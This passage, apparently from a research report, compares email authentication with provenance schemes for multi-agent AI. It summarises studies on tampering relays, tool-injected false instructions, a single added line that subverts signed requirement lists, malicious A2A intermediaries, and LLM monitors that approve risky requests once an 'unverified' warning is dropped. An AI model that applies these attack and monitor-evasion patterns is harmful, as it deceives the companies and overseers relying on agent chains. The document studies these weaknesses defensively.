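Under *PCM* (Proof-Carrying Messages), the agent holds no keys. A separate service, the signer, decides whether each tool call may go ahead and records it in a log that the agent cannot write to. For calls that matter, a separate program runs the tool and reports the result to the signer. If the agent runs the tool itself, the signer logs the result as the agent's own report, which can never be used to prove a claim.

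The log is a Merkle tree. The signer hashes each record, combines the hashes in pairs, combines the results in pairs again, and continues until one hash remains. It signs that last hash together with the number of records. To show that a record belongs to the log, a sender supplies the record and the neighbouring hashes on the way up:

```
hashes needed  =  log₂(number of records), rounded up
1,000,000 records  →  20 hashes
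```

A receiver can therefore check one record without seeing the other 999,999 or contacting the signer.

A message may contain four types of claim: that a test command passed, that a named person approved something, that the agent reached a certain host, or that it wrote a file with certain contents. The receiver classes each claim as proven, unproven or failed. It should treat an unproven claim, such as one without evidence, as the sender's word. A claim fails if it is malformed, or if its evidence fails verification or doesn't support it.

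### What the purchasing agent could verify

Suppose the second firm uses this system. Its agent fetches the price list itself, saves a copy, condenses it and sends this message:

```
to:      purchasing agent
text:    "1,240 euros a unit"
claims:  reached_host   supplier.example
         file_written   /work/price-list.txt, <hash of file>
```

The purchasing agent already has the public key of the second firm's signer. It checks the signature, confirms that the message is addressed to it and that it has not received the message before, and examines the evidence for both claims.

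| Question | Answer from the message |
|---|---|
| Did the agent reach `supplier.example`? | proven, if a separate program ran the fetch |
| Did it save exactly this text? | proven, if a separate program wrote the file |
| Did the text come from the supplier? | not shown by either claim |
| Does "1,240 euros a unit" represent the text fairly? | no type of claim covers this |
| Are the terms still current? | not shown |
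| Did the agent also read a newer list and ignore it? | not shown, because the sender chooses which records to include |

In the third row, one record shows a connection to the supplier and another shows a file, but neither shows that the file contains what the supplier sent. An agent could visit the supplier's site and then save an invented list. If the supplier signed its lists, the invented one would fail verification.

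The purchasing agent can check that signature because the evidence for a saved file includes the text that the agent wrote. The purchasing agent therefore has the whole list and can find the minimum order in it, but the message carrying this evidence has to be at least as long as the list. The nearest equivalent in email is a mailing list that attaches the original message.

The evidence covers only one hop, because the receiver rejects records from any session but the sender's. If the research firm's agent had fetched the list, the records would belong to that agent's session, and the second firm could not use them to support its own claims.

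### Permissions that can only shrink

Proof-Carrying Messages also limit what an agent may ask for. A person approves the exact terms of a first grant, and each agent that passes it on may only narrow it:

```
manager grants:           orders up to 30,000 euros, until 18:00
purchasing agent grants:  orders up to 25,000 euros, until 17:00
ordering agent requests:  an order for 24,800 euros
```

In the notation of sets, if C₀ is the first grant's conditions and Cₙ the last's:

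```
orders allowed by Cₙ  ⊆  …  ⊆  orders allowed by C₀
```

The signer refuses to issue a wider grant, and the receiver checks the whole chain again in case the signer made a mistake. The order for 24,800 euros is within the limits, so it passes, even though 20 units are below the supplier's minimum. The grant still keeps the loss below 25,000 euros. An order for the full 50 units would cost 62,000 euros, so it would fail.

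Nobody can withdraw a grant before it expires, so the signer limits a first grant to 24 hours. All grants in a chain must come from the signer that signed the message, so the buyer can't use a chain to delegate authority to an agent under another firm's signer. The supplier can still check an order from the buyer's own agent.

### Ten false claims out of 712

*PCM* tests the system on 926 messages based on real test runs, web fetches, file writes and approvals. The sender lied in 712 of them, and the receiver accepted 10 of the lies. All 10 cited real events that no longer reflected the current state. In five, a program had passed its tests and then failed them after a change. In the other five, the agent had overwritten a file. A price list that changed after the agent saved it would cause the same problem.

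The receiver proved 76 of 78 honest claims. The other two involved sites that returned "page not found". The agent had reached them, but the log recorded the fetch as an error. The test plan required no accepted lies and proof of at least 99% of honest claims, so the system missed both targets.

Agent2Agent (A2A), a common protocol for messages between agents, has no integrity fields in its messages, and a plain A2A receiver accepted all 712 lies. A more telling comparison combined three existing methods (signed purchase permissions, receipts from a public log and signed web requests), which together still let through 365 lies. A sender could cite a true record in support of a false claim because no rule specified which records could prove which claims. Although the comparison used models of those methods built from their specifications, and the designer of Proof-Carrying Messages chose the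 types of lie, this explanation for the gap is convincing.

The test also exposed errors in the design. At first, a receiver could accept a person's approval of a 5-dollar refund as support for a 50-dollar request. The revised version can check that the approval covers the current request. In another case, two programs read the network address `127.0.0.1` differently, so the evidence seemed to prove that the agent had contacted a machine it had never reached. The rules now leave a claim unproven if it depends on an address in such an ambiguous form.

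Most messages with one claim were 4 to 6 kB long, and checking a message took about a millisecond. A planned extension would have the sender include every record since the claimed event, so that a later failure or overwrite in the same session would be visible. Each record would add about 1 kB.

### Who vouches for the signer

A mailing list that attaches Alice's message passes on the bank's signature, which the list can't forge. In a Proof-Carrying Message, a service on the sender's side signs the evidence. If the second firm runs that service and is dishonest, it can write whatever it likes into the log. *PCM* acknowledges that a verifier checks that the signer signed, "not that the signer was *right*". Anyone who steals the signer's key can forge messages, grants and log records.

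Independent witnesses can help expose a log operator who shows different histories to different people. A witness signs the log only if it is consistent with the version the witness checked before. But the witness's signature doesn't show whether a record was true when the signer entered it. Messages and grants have no witness signatures.

The design therefore moves trust from the agent to the company that operates the signer. This helps when the company is honest but an attacker has misled its agent, because the agent can't produce false evidence. It doesn't protect the purchasing company from a dishonest supplier of summaries. An outside company could run the signer instead, but the purchasing company would then need a reason to trust that company.

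Other proposals have the same weakness in different forms. In version 0.1 of *HDP* (2026), a protocol for recording what a person authorised agents to do, one key signs every hop. Five signed hops therefore show only that the holder of that key recorded five hops, not that five parties each made a statement. The next version is due to give each agent its own key. *Notarized Agents* surveys several receipt schemes and finds a similar arrangement in some of them, including a commercial product in which the component that signs receipts is inside the operator's own trust boundary.

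*Notarized Agents* proposes that the supplier sign the receipt instead, so that the second firm can't invent it. This gives a buyer who distrusts the second firm stronger evidence, as long as the supplier isn't helping that firm to deceive. But the supplier has to take part, whereas Proof-Carrying Messages work with any website.

### A trace in the wording itself

All these records are sent with the text or stored separately from it, and people often copy the text without them. Firefox Relay similarly deleted all earlier authentication fields from email. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes Implicit Execution Tracing, which marks each agent's writing as the agent produces it.

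A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every possible token and picks one at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely to be picked. The method makes small changes to the scores based on the agent's secret key and the preceding text. The tokens whose scores it raises then appear slightly more often than chance would predict.

An auditor who holds all the agents' keys can look for these patterns later:

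```
x(j, a)  =  how strongly agent a's key favours token j
f(t, a)  =  average of x(j, a) over 64 tokens, starting at t
margin   =  highest f at t  −  second-highest f at t
```

The average is positive for the agent that wrote the passage and stays near zero for any other agent. A shift in the margin suggests that another agent took over, and the auditor uses such shifts to divide the text into passages.

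With four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the correct agent. Two language models identifying the agents from the text alone reached at most 32%. Marking the text had no significant effect on scores in two sets of arithmetic and maths problems.

Nian and colleagues also tested whether the traces help explain failures. They removed the agents' names from records of failed tasks and asked which agent was responsible. Existing methods were right at most 4% of the time. With the traces, accuracy rose to between 21% and 25%, still well below the 33% to 54% achieved with the names in place.

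The mark is tied to the content, like a DKIM signature, but needs no header field. It weakens gradually as the text is edited, whereas changing one word breaks a DKIM signature. Translating the text into Chinese and back reduced accuracy by about five percentage points, as did replacing a tenth of the passages with unmarked text. Because the mark tolerates edits, checking it gives a statistical estimate and can't show that the wording is intact.

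Unlike in DKIM, the same secret key creates and detects the mark, so the auditor, or anyone who steals the auditor's keys, could write text that appears to come from any of the agents. Nian and colleagues assume that the agents cooperate and the auditor is trustworthy, and they exclude forgery and deliberate removal of the mark from their scope.

The method wouldn't help with "1,240 euros a unit", because the phrase is far shorter than the 64 tokens the auditor averages over. In a longer summary, the second firm's agent would choose new words and leave its own mark on them, so the auditor would learn who wrote the summary but not where the price came from. The method is better suited to finding out which of several agents wrote a paragraph containing a mistake in a long report that someone has pasted into an email.

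## Experiments on what survives when agents pass work along

ARC showed that an intact record doesn't guarantee honest intermediaries or a true message. Three studies from late 2026 let us apply the same distinction to AI agents. One tracks a user's requirements down a chain of models, another tracks a warning that a claim is unverified, and the third tracks the claim's meaning.

### A request with two requirements

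*Signed but Not Safe*, from November, gave agents fictional company requests simple enough for a program to score exactly. In one of them, the agents had to turn three settings on (1) or off (0):

```
required:   if admin_grant is 1, security_review must be 1
required:   if security_review is 1, vendor_vpn must be 0
preferred:  admin_grant = 1, vendor_vpn = 1, security_review = 0
```

The preferences conflict with the second requirement. Turning on `admin_grant` makes a security review mandatory, which rules out the `vendor_vpn` that the team would also like. An agent that is never told about the second requirement therefore has good reason to break it.

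Only the first agent reads the request. It writes a handoff for two workers, who each propose some of the settings, and for a merging agent, which makes the final decision. The study compared four main kinds of handoff:

- Free text states the requirements in ordinary prose.
- Structured text puts each requirement in its own entry in JSON, a common data format.
- An unsigned list gives each requirement as an exact quotation from the request, with a rule that a program can evaluate. The program drops any quotation that isn't in the request and later checks the decision against every rule. If the decision breaks one, the merging agent gets a second try, after which the system refuses to act.
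- A signed list works in the same way, but receivers verify a signature on it before they start.

The main model was Qwen3-8B, a small open model. It handled 48 requests under five conditions, for a total of 1,440 runs including two further kinds of handoff. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended in an unsafe decision, meaning one that took effect and broke at least one of the user's requirements.

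| Condition | Free text | Structured text | Unsigned list | Signed list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 62.5 | 56.2 | 14.6 | 14.6 |
| A relay shortens the handoff | 75.0 | 56.2 | 14.6 | 14.6 |
| A relay weakens or removes a requirement | 91.7 | 91.7 | 79.2 | 0 |
| A tool tells one worker that the requirement has changed | 75.0 | 64.6 | 14.6 | 14.6 |
| A tool tells the merging agent that the requirement is only advice | 60.4 | 52.1 | 12.5 | 12.5 |

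### What the signature prevented

Signing made a difference only when the relay tampered with the list. The relay had no key, so the signed list failed verification every time it was altered. This follows from how signatures work, and the paper treats it as a sanity check. The result for the unsigned list is more informative. The program enforced the forged rule, and four runs in five ended in an unsafe decision.

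In the other four conditions, the signed and unsigned lists did equally well, so their improvement over structured text came from the program's check. The paper's main result is that unsafe decisions under attack fell from 69.4% with structured text to 9.0% with signed lists. That drop combines the effects of the check and the signatures.

The check prevented harm mostly by refusing to act. Without an attack, the system with signed lists refused in 39.6% of runs and reached a correct decision in 43.8%, the same share as with structured text. When an attacker altered the list, the system rejected it and had no way to get the original, so it never reached a correct decision. An attacker can therefore still stop the work by altering the list.

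Two other open models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-4-12b, each handled 36 requests. Tampering led to unsafe decisions in 83.3% and 100% of their runs with structured text, and in none with signed lists. Without tampering, these models rarely broke a requirement with structured text (2.8% and 8.3%) and did slightly worse with signed lists (11.1% and 16.7%), because the program enforced rules that the first agent had written down wrongly. For models that make few mistakes of their own, the reason to use signing is to protect against tampering. OpenAI's low-cost GPT-5.6-luna showed the same pattern over twelve requests, but the study tested no flagship model.

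These results support the lesson from email that a signature protects exact text between the signer and the receiver. A signed list also breaks as easily as a DKIM signature. The relay that shortened handoffs broke only 2.1% of the signed lists, but it had instructions to keep their format. A relay that condensed the lists freely would break more of them.

### Mistakes made before signing

Even without an attack, 14.6% of Qwen3-8B's runs with signed lists ended in an unsafe decision. To find the cause, the researchers replaced the first agent's list with a perfect one. Correct decisions without an attack rose from 43.8% to 60.4%, and unsafe decisions disappeared in every condition, so the ones that remained with signed lists had all come from errors in the first agent's list.

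The first agent often quoted the request accurately but misunderstood it. Of the 139 items that passed the program's initial checks, 54 were preferences that the agent had recorded as requirements. Checking that a quotation appears in the request can't catch this kind of error.

An attacker can exploit the same weakness. In a further experiment, the researchers added one line to the request before the first agent read it. The line withdrew the requirement, rewrote it or told the agent to leave it out. Unsafe decisions rose sharply, and every one of them came from a list that was already wrong when the system signed it:

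| Model | Unsafe with signed lists, no attack | Unsafe with the added line | Ordinary requests refused by an extra check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.6% | 37.5% | 45.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 11.1% | 63.9% | 11.1% |
| gemma-4-12b | 16.7% | 97.2% | 22.2% |

The last column refers to a possible remedy, a program that checks for sentences with words such as "must" before signing. It refuses to sign if the list doesn't cover them properly. Applied to the recorded runs, it blocked all 76 unsafe decisions that followed the added line. It also refused many ordinary requests. Of the 22 it refused for Qwen3-8B, seven would have led to unsafe decisions and four to correct ones, while the other 11 had already ended without a decision. The researchers took some of the program's word lists from the attacks, so these results are a best case, and a differently worded attack might get through.

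In a partial parallel from email, Office 365 once sealed incorrect authentication results, and the seals still verified. But an email's originating server signs the text the sender wrote, whereas the first agent here signs its own interpretation of what the user wrote. An error can therefore enter a chain of agents before the first signature, even when the user and every company involved are honest. Having the user confirm the list, or including the user's own words in the final check, would address this more directly than better signatures.

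### A program and a model check the same decisions

The study also tested whether a model could do the program's job. In the runs where a tool gave false instructions, Qwen3-8B's first decision broke a requirement 61 times. Both checkers saw the same list and the same decision:

| Checker | Bad decisions caught | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Program | 48 of 61 | 78.7% |
| Model | 36 of 61 | 59.0% |

The program applied every rule correctly, so its 13 misses came from errors in the list. The model had the same faulty list and made mistakes of its own. Its false-alarm rate on 28 correct decisions was also 43 percentage points higher than the program's.

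This comparison is clear only for Qwen3-8B. The other two models produced 4 and 11 bad decisions, too few to tell the checkers apart. A stronger model or a better prompt might have narrowed the gap. The program also had an advantage because every requirement was a simple rule about numbers, and it couldn't have judged whether a summary was fair.

Using a model as a checker gave little protection against tampering. When the checker decided whether a handoff in structured text could proceed, 52.1% to 94.4% of tampered runs still ended in unsafe decisions, depending on the model. This happened because the checker compared each decision with the forged requirement, and the two matched.

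The researchers recorded their predictions before the runs that tested them, which makes it easier to separate confirmed results from hopes:

| Prediction | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b | gemma-4-12b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under attack, signed lists lead to fewer unsafe decisions than structured text | confirmed | confirmed | confirmed |
| Under tampering, signed lists lead to fewer unsafe decisions than unsigned ones | confirmed | confirmed | confirmed |
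| A program catches more bad decisions than a model | confirmed | too few cases | too few cases |
| Without an attack, signing changes the rate of correct decisions by less than five points | not established | not established | confirmed |
| One added line before signing makes signed lists less safe | confirmed | confirmed | confirmed |

They made the last prediction after seeing the main results but before running the new attack. It is still only a hypothesis that a check before signing would stop an attacker who adapts to it.

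### A2A signs the agent's card but not its messages

A2A, a protocol that companies use to connect their agents, doesn't provide the signatures that these experiments used. In version 1.0, an agent publishes a card with its name, address and skills, and the card can be signed. But *Package lf.a2a.v1*, Google Cloud's field-by-field reference, lists no field for a hash or signature in messages or in artifacts, which are the results of a task. A hash or signature would have to go in the general-purpose fields that both have for extra data.

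Ghumare (2026) explains in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, that signing a card protects its contents, but a company must decide separately whether to trust the organisation that holds the key. *A2ABreak* points out that signing is optional and that agents authenticate one another strictly hop by hop.

This leaves the purchasing agent in much the same position as a mail server that has only SPF. It can authenticate the second firm's agent over a secure connection, but not the supplier's price. Two companies could agree to put signatures in the extra data. *Signed but Not Safe* suggests signing lists of requirements in the standard form that A2A already uses for cards. But without a shared rule, a third company's agent couldn't tell where to find a signature or what it covered.

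### How an unverified claim comes to look verified

A purchasing agent may also receive a claim that somebody has approved an order. If nobody has checked the approval, the next agent needs to know that. *Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, September 2026) measured what happens when the next agent receives the claim without the warning that it is unchecked.

Hu wrote 40 requests that would be acceptable only with permission, such as giving a contractor temporary access to a dashboard, and 16 safe ones. A model acting as a monitor approved or refused each request after reading one of four notes. The first didn't mention permission. The second began with "(UNVERIFIED)" and reported that a planning agent asserted the action was authorised. The third simply called the action authorised, and the fourth added "VERIFIED". The table shows the approval rates of five of the 11 monitors for the 40 risky requests.

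| Monitor | No claim | Marked unverified | Warning removed | Marked verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.3% | 5.2% | 60.1% | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75.1% | 8.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.5% | 6.0% | 98.5% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.0% | 48.0% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 91.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

For the first four, removing the warning had almost the same effect as verifying the claim. Mail servers, by contrast, treat a message without a valid signature as unauthenticated. Hu's results support that rule, because a receiver that treats a missing warning as approval is safe only if every earlier hop preserves every warning.

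Mistral-7B approved everything, even when shown the warning. Five monitors clearly responded to the warning, but the other six already approved too many of the marked requests for the warning to be much use.

Agents lose such warnings even without an attacker. In a sample of 60 summaries by five models, 10% to 13% dropped the warning's meaning entirely. Models that compressed notes for an agent's memory lost it in 36% to 90% of notes. *Facts Without Rules* (2026) describes a similar loss, in which summaries keep a fact but drop a restriction such as "for the scheduler only".

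Hu then joined a summariser, a memory compressor and a monitor into one chain. The three monitors tested approved 0% to 5% of risky requests when the warning was intact, and 57% to 81% after the chain. They also refused 47% to 100% of safe requests while the warning was visible, but stopped refusing them after the chain. So the warning had made the monitors more cautious about all requests without helping them tell safe ones from risky ones.

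A better summariser kept the words of the warning in 98% of cases, but two monitors still approved 43% and 48% of the risky requests. Its summaries tended to state the authorisation first and add "Verification not available" at the end, where a monitor could easily miss that it referred to the authorisation.

Other wording fixes were also unreliable. Instructing monitors to accept only verified permission worked for two models, but it made a third more vulnerable and led another to refuse many safe requests. When the status was put in a separate data field, one summariser kept it about 87% of the time and another only 10%. The second summariser always kept the status when it was written in plain prose.

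These results suggest that ARC's approach of passing on the results of earlier checks may work less well for AI agents than for email. Mail software copies a field that reads `dmarc=fail` without rephrasing it, but a model may rewrite it along with everything else, and the next model may not act on it. Hu recommends attaching the status to the specific claim as structured data and having the monitor read it directly, but did not build or test such a system. Most of the monitors were small, older models, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current flagship models.

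### Sending the source and status with a claim

Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, came closer to testing Hu's recommendation. They took claims from the fact-checking dataset FEVER that the available evidence could neither confirm nor refute. Each claim passed through five agents, each of which had to write a short "verified summary" for the next, although none could verify anything.

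In one version the agents passed on only text. In the other, they also passed on a record of the claim's support status, source, evidence and history. Cao and Dou tested five small open models (Gemma 3 4B, Granite 3.3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B), first with the same model at every hop and then with all five in a fixed order. They ran each claim three times in each set-up. A separate language model compared the final text with the original claim:

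| After five hops | Same model, text only | Same model, with record | Mixed models, text only | Mixed models, with record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | 62.67% | 96.95% | 31.33% | 95.73% |
| Added information | 14.67% | 0.49% | 28.93% | 0.67% |
| Lost part of the claim | 3.87% | 0.04% | 6.73% | 0.13% |
| Contradicted the claim | 11.37% | 1.57% | 20.67% | 2.07% |
| Lost the claim altogether | 7.43% | 0.95% | 12.33% | 1.40% |

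The damage didn't build up evenly. In the same-model chains, 74.73% of the claims kept their meaning after the first hop. If each later hop had done as much harm, few would have survived:

```
0.7473^5  ≈  0.23
```

In fact 62.67% did, so most of the change happened in the first rewrite. The largest drop in the mixed chain came at the fourth hop, where Mistral reduced the share from 79.27% to 41.60%. Mistral always came fourth, so the test can't show whether the model or its position caused the drop. If the model did, the result would resemble email forwarding, where one weak intermediary can spoil a chain.

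The record appears to help a great deal, though the reason isn't clear. Agents with a record had to return the claim in a separate field, and they may have just copied it. In the mixed chain, every claim kept its meaning for the first three hops, which suggests copying. The claims were also short, so there was little to condense. If the agents were copying, the experiment supports what plain email forwarding already showed, that unchanged text is easy to protect. It is weaker evidence about an agent that must turn a long price list into one sentence.

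Mistral returned the record complete and correct only 64.60% of the time, so at most that share of records can have come through every hop correctly. Granite, the last agent, did so 99.93% of the time, but the test compared its record only with the one it had just received, so earlier agents' errors didn't lower its score. Software that copied the record without involving the model would avoid these copying errors, and a signature would reveal them.

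Cao and Dou acknowledge that their method doesn't verify claims, so even a perfectly preserved claim was no better supported at the end than at the beginning. They don't state how many claims they used or give confidence intervals, which makes it hard to judge how precise the percentages are. The differences are probably too large to be due to chance, but the study doesn't show which part of the record produced them.

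### A dishonest company with a valid key

Email's distinction between an intact message, an honest intermediary and a true statement shows where the evidence is thin:

| Study | Intact message | Honest intermediary | True statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Signed but Not Safe* | tested, with and without tampering | tested only with a relay that had no key | tested only as whether the list matched the request |
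| Hu | tested for one warning | no dishonest intermediary | not tested |
| Cao and Dou | tested without an attacker | no dishonest intermediary | unknown for every claim |

None of these experiments included a company that lies in a message signed with its own valid key. In *Signed but Not Safe*, the agent that wrote the list was honest, though sometimes mistaken, and all the agents ran inside one program. Cao and Dou tested the longest chain, but it had only five hops and one operator. The purchasing company's hardest case has all the features these experiments lacked, since the company may receive a summary through several firms it doesn't know, any of which could profit from changing it.

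*A2ABreak* analyses the rules of the A2A protocol and finds that an agent can obey all of them, with every optional safeguard switched on, and still advertise skills it doesn't have, accept confidential work and return invented results. A malicious intermediary can also collect login credentials that others send through it, because the protocol doesn't pass the original requester's identity from hop to hop. The analysis shows that these attacks are possible under the rules, but doesn't measure how often they would succeed against working systems.

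Wang and Wang tested mail providers with a forged ARC set, and their test would be a good model for that measurement. Repeating it with purchasing agents would show whether any of them makes Zoho's mistake.

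## What gets a provenance standard adopted

Even a record format that passed every such test would help a purchasing agent only if companies earlier in the chain used it. Most popular domains took years to adopt email's authentication methods, largely because the people who had to do the work gained little from it.

### Who does the work and who gains

For *Towards the Adoption of Anti-spoofing Protocols* (2017), Hu, Peng and Wang wrote to the administrators of 4,000 popular domains to ask why adoption was so slow, and recruited nine. One, at a university, said that an email provider has little reason to set up SPF for its own domain but wants everyone who writes to its customers to do so. The study reports the settings of eight organisations. Seven checked incoming mail with SPF, DKIM and DMARC, but only three published both an SPF and a DMARC record.

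The incentive to publish follows from how the checks work, even though nine volunteers can't represent all mail operators. When a bank publishes a DMARC record, it mostly protects people who use other mail providers. The bank still has a reason to publish one, because forged notices damage its reputation. A company that sends little mail has less reason, though criminals can forge its domain just as easily. Two of the administrators said that receivers generally didn't penalise a domain for having no records, and one of them was waiting for more people to join.

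Intermediaries have even less to gain. Under DKIM2 the club has to install new software and write recipes, while Bob's server gets the evidence and Alice gets her name back in the From field. The club benefits only if receivers act on the recipes, and it can already get its mail delivered by rewriting the From address.

A chain also needs more participants before anyone benefits. Suppose half of all senders, half of all intermediaries and half of all receivers have adopted a method, independently of one another. The share of messages it covers from end to end is:

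```
DMARC, direct mail:                   0.5^2  =  25%
DKIM2, through two intermediaries:    0.5^4  ≈   6%
DKIM2, through five intermediaries:   0.5^7  ≈   0.8%
```

Real adoption is less uniform than this. If Google Groups adopted DKIM2, many mailing lists would get it the same day. But a message that passed through even one small forwarder without DKIM2 would still lack a complete chain.

### Reports on who uses a domain's name

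DMARC gives domain owners something in return for their work: the summaries that receivers send them, known as aggregate reports. Suppose Bob's provider sends the bank this one for a single day:

| Sending machine | Messages | SPF | DKIM | DMARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 192.0.2.10 | 9,200 | pass for `bank.example` | pass for `bank.example` | pass |
| 198.51.100.20 | 14 | pass for `club.example` | fail | fail |
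| 203.0.113.7 | 3,100 | fail | no signature | fail |

The first machine is the bank's own, and the second runs the club's mailing list. The third may belong to a forger, or to a payroll company the bank hired but forgot to authorise. The bank can find out who runs the third machine, give a genuine contractor a DKIM key, and only then ask receivers to reject mail that still fails authentication.

*From Matrix to Metrics* (Länge, Ballreich and colleagues, 2026) checked 100,000 popular domains every day from April to December 2025. At the start, 78.2% of valid DMARC records named an address for reports. During the study, 810 domains that already requested reports moved directly from a policy that gave recipients no protection to full rejection with reports. Only 61 domains that had not requested reports made the same move, although the first group was only 2.3 times as large at the start. The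 reports probably helped, but owners who request them may also worry more about forgery.

Reports are useful only if they arrive and somebody reads them. Länge and colleagues found 625 invalid records on the first day, and 324 of these had a reporting address that was faulty or whose mail server couldn't be found. Sean Kamath, who runs two small mail servers for family, wrote in a comment on Berezin's *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* that there was no time to process the reports and that a stricter policy might make delivery worse.

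### The large mailbox providers set conditions

Google, Yahoo and Microsoft changed the incentive by making delivery depend on authentication:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 2022 | Gmail starts to require some form of authentication on incoming mail |
| February 2024 | Gmail requires SPF or DKIM from every sender, and SPF, DKIM and a DMARC record from bulk senders; Yahoo begins to enforce its own rules |
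| May 2025 | Microsoft sets similar conditions for bulk mail to Outlook.com |
| November 2025 | Gmail steps up enforcement, with temporary and permanent rejections |

Kumaran (2023) announced Google's 2024 rules in *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*, four months before they took effect. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* defines a bulk sender as one that sends close to 5,000 messages or more to personal Gmail accounts within 24 hours. Google counts mail from all of a domain's subdomains together, and a domain that reaches the limit once is permanently classed as a bulk sender. Yahoo's *FAQs* give no threshold. Yahoo also counts forged messages, so the owner of a forged domain can't avoid the rules by sending little mail.

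Google's *Email sender guidelines* allow the required DMARC policy to be `none`, so a domain can comply without asking anyone to block forgeries. Bulk senders must also align the From address of direct mail with SPF or DKIM. If mail fails these requirements, Gmail's error codes show whether SPF failed, DKIM failed, the DMARC record was missing or the From address was not aligned, so the sender knows what to repair. A club that used ARC, by contrast, could not tell whether its seal had made any difference.

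Microsoft announced its rules on 2 April 2025 in *Strengthening Email Ecosystem* (Puneeth, 2025). On 29 April, six days before the rules took effect, it changed how it would treat failing mail. According to Microsoft's *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines*, such mail goes to the junk folder first and may be rejected later. The support page *Fix NDR error "550 5.7.515" in Outlook.com* is for senders whose mail Microsoft has already rejected.

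### Receivers' rules and published standards

DMARC's specification appeared in 2015. In October 2017 only 4.6% of the million most popular domains had a valid record, according to *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* (2018). EasyDMARC's *2026 DMARC Adoption & Enforcement Report* (2026) gives later figures for 1.8 million domains: 29.1% in 2023, 47.7% in 2025 and 52.1% in early 2026. The approximate growth was:

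```
2017 to 2023:         (29.1 − 4.6) / 6   ≈  4 points a year
2023 to 2025:         (47.7 − 29.1) / 2  ≈  9 points a year
2025 to early 2026:    52.1 − 47.7       ≈  4 points
```

The first line mixes two different lists of domains, and EasyDMARC sells DMARC services, but other sources also suggest that adoption grew faster after the new rules. Red Sift, another vendor, reports in *2 million organizations embrace dmarc compliance* that adoption from February to December 2024 was more than twice as fast as in the same period of 2023. Berezin sees a step in the adoption curve when the Google and Yahoo rules arrived. In a survey for Mailgun's *The year of Yahooglesoft*, 49.5% of senders who knew about the rules changed their email programmes in response, and 79% of those updated their authentication.

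Google's own figures are weaker evidence because they measure how many unauthenticated messages Gmail users received, which would fall if Gmail refused such mail, even if no sender changed anything. Kumaran reports a 75% drop after the 2022 requirement, and Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* repeats a figure of 65% for the 2024 rules.

A government order had a similar effect to the providers' rules. In 2017 the United States told its civilian federal agencies to adopt SPF, DKIM and DMARC within a year and to work towards `p=reject`. *The Coverage Gap* (2026) reports that DMARC adoption among these agencies rose from about 14% to over 91% within 18 months. The agencies had no choice, so their response doesn't show what a private company would do, but they adopted the same specification that most domains were ignoring.

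The best explanation is that the DMARC standard made adoption possible, and receivers' 2024 rules then made it urgent. Receivers couldn't have demanded DMARC records without an agreed format. But adoption had grown well before 2024, so the rules can't account for all of it. DMARC moved onto the IETF's standards track only in May 2026, after about half of the popular domains had adopted it, so that status can't have caused their adoption.

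Many senders did only what the rules required. In Berezin's July 2026 data, 458,467 of the million most popular domains published a DMARC record, but only 46.9% of those asked receivers to quarantine or reject all failing mail. The most common record, on 58,064 domains, was `v=DMARC1; p=none;`, with no address for reports. Berezin argues, fairly, that such a record protects nobody. A weak policy that requests reports is easier to defend, since the new DMARC standard advises against `p=reject` for domains whose users post to mailing lists.

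The rules also put the burden on originators. Google sensibly exempts forwarded and mailing-list mail from its alignment requirement, since a sender can't control what a list does. But this means forwarders and lists don't have to adopt anything new to satisfy that requirement. The closest thing to a rule for intermediaries is Apple's reported demand for ARC headers on mail forwarded to iCloud. Email is therefore good evidence that large receivers can make senders publish records, but very little evidence that they can make every intermediary maintain a chain.

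### Deploying DKIM2 in two stages

The profile that Moccia proposed in April 2026 tries to make DKIM2 useful before every intermediary supports all of it. Under the first stage, DKIM2-core, each participating server signs the envelope addresses and a hash of the current body. It also records changes to header fields. The club would record its subject tag like this:

```
DKIM2-Mod: i=2; seq=1; field=Subject; del="Thursday's meeting"
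DKIM2-Mod: i=2; seq=1; field=Subject; new="[club] Thursday's meeting"
```

If the body hash changes between two hops, Bob's server can identify which domain changed the body but not what it changed. The optional second stage, DKIM2-extended, adds recipes for the body.

Moccia's argument is about who has to do the work. Universities and small providers may handle a lot of mail with few engineers, so they add new checks through milters and similar filters. SPF, DKIM and DMARC spread this way. The first stage can run in such a filter because it doesn't require keeping any record of earlier messages. A server that writes body recipes, however, may have to store the incoming version of a message until the edited one leaves.

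The profile also predicts that the servers that change mail most, such as virus filters and link scanners, will be the least likely to write recipes and will declare null recipes instead. Everyone would then bear the overhead of the recipe system, but only messages whose intermediaries all cooperated would benefit.

The first stage has better incentives. If a spammer replays a message signed by a large provider, a receiver can notice that the signed recipient doesn't match the actual one, even if nobody else uses DKIM2. Signing also protects the provider's reputation. Servers without DKIM2 pass the new fields on untouched, and receivers can fall back on DKIM and DMARC. However, an ordinary forwarder without DKIM2 causes the same mismatch, so the profile lets receivers accept such mail while adoption is incomplete, which weakens the protection against replay during that time.

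The larger risk is that operators never reach the second stage. DMARC also had an easy first stage, `p=none`, and a large share of domain owners never moved past it. If this happened with DKIM2, mailing lists would lose out, because Bob's server still couldn't reconstruct Alice's text. Moccia's fields also differ from those in the main DKIM2 draft, so early adopters might have to change their software again unless the working group accepts his format.

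A staged plan would be more convincing if large receivers said in advance what they would do with recipes. For example, they could promise to show the original author's name on list mail whose only declared changes were a familiar tag and footer. The club would then have a reason to write recipes before anyone forced it to.

### Who would enforce the agent standards

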